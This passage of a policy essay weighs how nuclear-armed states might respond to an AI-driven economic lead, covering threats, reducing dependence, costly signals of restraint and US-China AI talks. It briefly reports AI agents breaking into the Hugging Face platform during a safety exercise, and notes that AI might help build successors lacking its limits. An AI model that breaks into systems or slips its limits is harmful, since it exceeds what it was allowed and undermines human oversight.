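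In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) show that the case for early attack depends heavily on a sudden leap in military power. They argue that the prospect of a decisive military advantage from superintelligence would both tempt one state to race and give its rivals a reason to attack before it finished. The advantage would have to be great enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. If it arrived gradually, other states could develop their own systems and stay roughly level.

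If the arsenal is certain to survive, much of this motive for war disappears, although a leader might not feel certain. The fear of economic subjection remains. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might gain an advantage by spreading AGI through its economy rather than by developing it first. An attack on a single laboratory would do little to stop that spread.

Mazarr himself expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across different fields, with discoveries that take years to test and turn into products. He therefore doubts that there will be a single moment when one country can impose its will on everyone else. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual too, and think that using AI matters as much as the quality of the best model. If he is right, a preventive war is less likely. But a state that fears dominance without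 attack would still have little reason to feel reassured, because a rival could also gain lasting power over it gradually.

### Extending the nuclear threat

A nuclear-armed government could announce that it would treat certain kinds of economic or political harm as an attack. The United States moved partway toward this in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which said that it might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure. Pakistan's red lines, described above, go further than the review, which covered only attacks.

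Such an announcement would have some value, because a rival would know about the line before crossing it and a threat does not have to be very believable to prevent a small offence. In the earlier example, a rival that stands to gain 5 and could lose 100 backs down once it thinks the risk of war is above 4.8%. A government could therefore discourage a rival from shutting off its hospitals even if the rival thought the government was probably bluffing.

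But economic lines are easy to cross by accident. Companies go bankrupt, drop unprofitable customers and suffer technical failures, and each time the government has to respond or explain why the harm did not count.

A doubtful threat can quickly lose its force. Suppose outsiders see a 20% chance that a government means its economic threat, and that a government that meant it would go to war over half of all crossings. A rival considering a crossing then faces a 10% risk of war, which is enough to stop it. Then a foreign supplier fails, the power goes out for a day, and the government does nothing. Outsiders now see an 11% chance that it means the threat, and after another such failure only a 6% chance. The perceived risk of war from the next crossing is then about 3%, which is no longer enough to stop the rival.

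A government could avoid some of this damage by limiting its threat to deliberate acts by a foreign state. It would then have to prove who was responsible and what they intended, often during an emergency. In May 2021 a ransomware attack by criminals, apparently based in Russia, led the operator of the largest fuel pipeline on the US east coast to shut it for several days. The US government sensibly treated the attack as a crime, but the case shows that real disruption can occur without a clear act by a hostile government.

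It is uncertain whether an empty economic threat would also weaken a government's threat to retaliate against invasion. The political scientist Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it kept its word before. A failed economic threat would do little to prevent dominance, but if Press is right, it would do limited harm to a country's defence against invasion.

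A nuclear threat would be more believable if it covered only the deliberate withdrawal of essential services, but such a threat might scare off suppliers, since few companies would want a contract that could start a nuclear crisis if they ended it. It also would not apply to a rival that relied on trade or persuasion.

### Becoming less dependent

France tried to reduce its dependence on American computers in the 1960s, while it was building its nuclear arsenal. Washington had refused to license advanced machines for the French nuclear weapons programme, and in 1966 President Charles de Gaulle's government responded with the *Plan Calcul*, a programme to create a national computer industry. France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968, but it had much less success in becoming independent in computing. Its new computer company needed years of state support and in the mid-1970s merged with a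 firm in which the American company Honeywell had a large stake.

Independence in AI would require much more than a national computer company. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* compares the strengths and weaknesses of China with those of the United States and its partners across the whole supply chain, from raw materials and energy through chips, cloud services and models to the devices people use. The comparison includes makers of gas turbines, older chips and telecoms equipment. A country with an excellent model of its own might still need foreign chips to run it and foreign turbines to power them.

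A state can rely on foreign suppliers for some things, but it needs to know which of them could stop it from functioning and how long it could manage without them. Ordering organizations to use domestic products doesn't ensure that good ones exist. In March 2022 President Putin ordered Russian state bodies to stop using foreign software in important parts of critical infrastructure by January 2025, and many operators missed the deadline.

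The cost depends on how much worse the domestic substitute is. Suppose a country's economy would grow by 5% a year with the best foreign AI, 4% with a domestic substitute and 2% with neither.

| Policy over 15 years | Size of the economy at the end (start = 100) | Shortfall compared with unrestricted use |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI everywhere | 208 | None |
| Domestic AI in the most essential fifth of the economy, foreign AI elsewhere | 202 | 3% |
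| Domestic AI everywhere | 180 | 13% |
| No advanced AI | 135 | 35% |

The growth rates are only illustrative, but they show why a government might protect its ministries, power grid, hospitals and banks and let everyone else buy whatever AI they like. It would lose far less growth than by banning foreign AI altogether. A rival would still have some leverage, since losing the foreign systems that ran four-fifths of the economy would do great harm. The government could reduce that harm by requiring companies to keep a second system ready, as it already requires banks to keep capital for emergencies.

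Restricting foreign assistants would also reduce a rival's chances to persuade the public, though the political and economic costs discussed above would remain.

Countries that cannot afford this separately could work together. France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970, when American companies dominated the market for airliners. With Britain and Spain as partners and a great deal of public money, Airbus first overtook Boeing in annual deliveries in 2003. A group of followers can catch up in an industry with enormous costs, but 33 years would be far too long if an AI leader's economy were doubling every year.

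A joint AI project would also replace some of its members' dependence on the leader with dependence on the partner that hosted the data centres. Each member could keep a copy of the shared model so that a departing partner could not deprive the others of it. Chips would be harder to share because each can be in only one country at a time. For nuclear-armed members, distrust might be a bigger obstacle than cost. India and Pakistan would both benefit from a rival to American and Chinese AI, but it is hard to imagine either running its ministries on a system the other could switch off.

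Reducing dependence on the rival is the most direct answer to non-military dominance, because it weakens the rival's leverage instead of threatening to punish its use. If an arsenal gives the state time, as *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues, reducing dependence is probably the best use of it. The rival could still grow much faster, though, and the domestic substitute might fall further behind every year.

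### Promises from the leader

A leader might promise not to abuse its advantage. But a promise that suits the leader today may not suit it once it is far stronger, a problem Powell analysed. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable to avoid a preventive war against itself.

They call the act that other countries fear "trampling", which means using a decisive advantage from AI to undermine another country's survival. "Restraint" is a policy of not doing this even when it would be easy. They identify two main obstacles to convincing anyone of such restraint.

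The "power shift" problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain the leader today may be too small to restrain it later. If the United States deposited $1 trillion abroad as a guarantee of good behaviour, it would risk about 3% of its annual output. If AI then made its economy ten times larger, the deposit would equal only about 0.3% of annual output.

The "type shift" problem is that intentions change. Governments lose elections, and power may change the people who hold it. Even if outsiders were 90% sure that the present government had good intentions, a 20% chance of losing that good will at each of the next four elections would leave them only 37% sure of the government in power after the fourth (0.9 × 0.8⁴).

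One way to address these problems is costly signalling, which means backing a promise by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis | A state with bad intentions would pay it too |
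| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a military base abroad | A state with bad intentions would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Leaving money or chips with a third party | The amount may be too small to matter |

A leading state can't show that it means well by making a sacrifice it can't recover, because an aggressive leading state would also want to avoid a preventive war. The aggressive state may even be willing to sacrifice more, since it expects to gain more once it is strong enough to dominate others.

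Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it tried to dominate another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This arrangement could last indefinitely, whereas a deposit of money has to be returned eventually, after which the United States would be free to break its promise. But if the United States were very powerful, it might take the chips back by force.

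Chips abroad could also make host countries less dependent on the leader, though Patell and Guest do not propose them for that purpose. A host country with the models and engineers to use the chips could fall back on them if the leader cut it off. Business customers already buy similar protection, in which a third party holds a copy of a supplier's software and releases it if the supplier fails. An AI company would be very reluctant to risk its best model this way, but might agree to hand over a copy of an older one.

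The other approach is a "foreclosure guarantee", which would make trampling impossible or very difficult. The United States might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, or that refuse to use them even if the government asks. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse reliably. Other countries would also have to confirm that the known systems kept to the guarantee and that no secret ones existed. A system that passed every test might still help with research that led to a new weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits.

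Some of Patell and Guest's proposals would cover political interference as well as attack. They suggest that a guarantee might remove abilities such as running foreign influence operations. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. And they would tighten the rules on reporting American covert action to Congress. Under US law, covert action includes hidden attempts to influence political or economic conditions abroad, and in some circumstances the president can limit reports of it to eight members of Congress.

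None of this would prevent a leader from outgrowing everyone else. Patell and Guest's definition of restraint covers threats to a country's survival but not measures to preserve a balance of power. They contrast ruling as a tyrant with a better future in which the United States uses AI "to outgrow and out-innovate its adversaries". A leader could keep its word while its economy grew by 25% a year and another country's grew by 3%. If the two started at the same size, the leader's would be 18 times as large after 15 years. An AI system that respected sovereignty would presumably still sell its services to any ministry that wanted them.

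But a promise doesn't have to be perfect to reduce the risk of war. A worried government may be unsure whether AI can produce a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to obtain one, and whether the United States would use it to trample anyone. If the government gave the first a 50% chance, and each of the others a 50% chance assuming the earlier ones were true, it would see a 12.5% chance of trampling. Reassurance that cut the last probability to 20% would reduce the total to 5%, which might be low enough to make a preventive attack unattractive. The promise would need to last only until the government caught up or found another form of protection.

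### Preparing to ride out the transition

RAND researchers have proposed combining promises with better protection. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He also proposes better intelligence on AI progress, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and a broad effort to protect infrastructure and society from AI-related harm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise recommend making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. They draw on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, and they are more concerned with avoiding disaster than with winning the race to AGI.

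Like an arsenal, their plan mainly defends against attack and escalation. It could help indirectly, since a government that expects to survive the transition is under less pressure to strike early. Of Mazarr's four measures, continued investment bears most directly on economic dominance. That advice is realistic for Washington and Beijing, but Pakistan and North Korea can't stay near the front of AI development just by deciding to.

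### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to discuss AI risks, though so far they have talked more about accidents and misuse than about the balance of power. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one purpose was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

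They agreed on more detail when Xi visited Washington in September. The two governments would hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI, the next by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American side calls the arrangement the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

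Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with events such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He said China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

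On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that both sides also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that Trump and Xi planned to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, around an Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

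A working channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous mistake. In July 2026, according to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If something similar happened to a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for a deliberate American attack unless Washington quickly explained what had happened.

The trade talks that accompany the AI dialogue may affect economic dependence more than the dialogue itself. The United States and China are discussing tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and Washington is still pressing China over rare earth shortages. Bessent said the United States wants to reduce its risks from trade with China without ending that trade. Neither country can easily dictate terms as long as each needs something from the other.

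The other seven nuclear-armed states are not part of the AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing. An incident channel between those two would not have helped India when the American order of June 2026 cut off its access to Anthropic's best models, because the cutoff was a deliberate decision by a friendly government.
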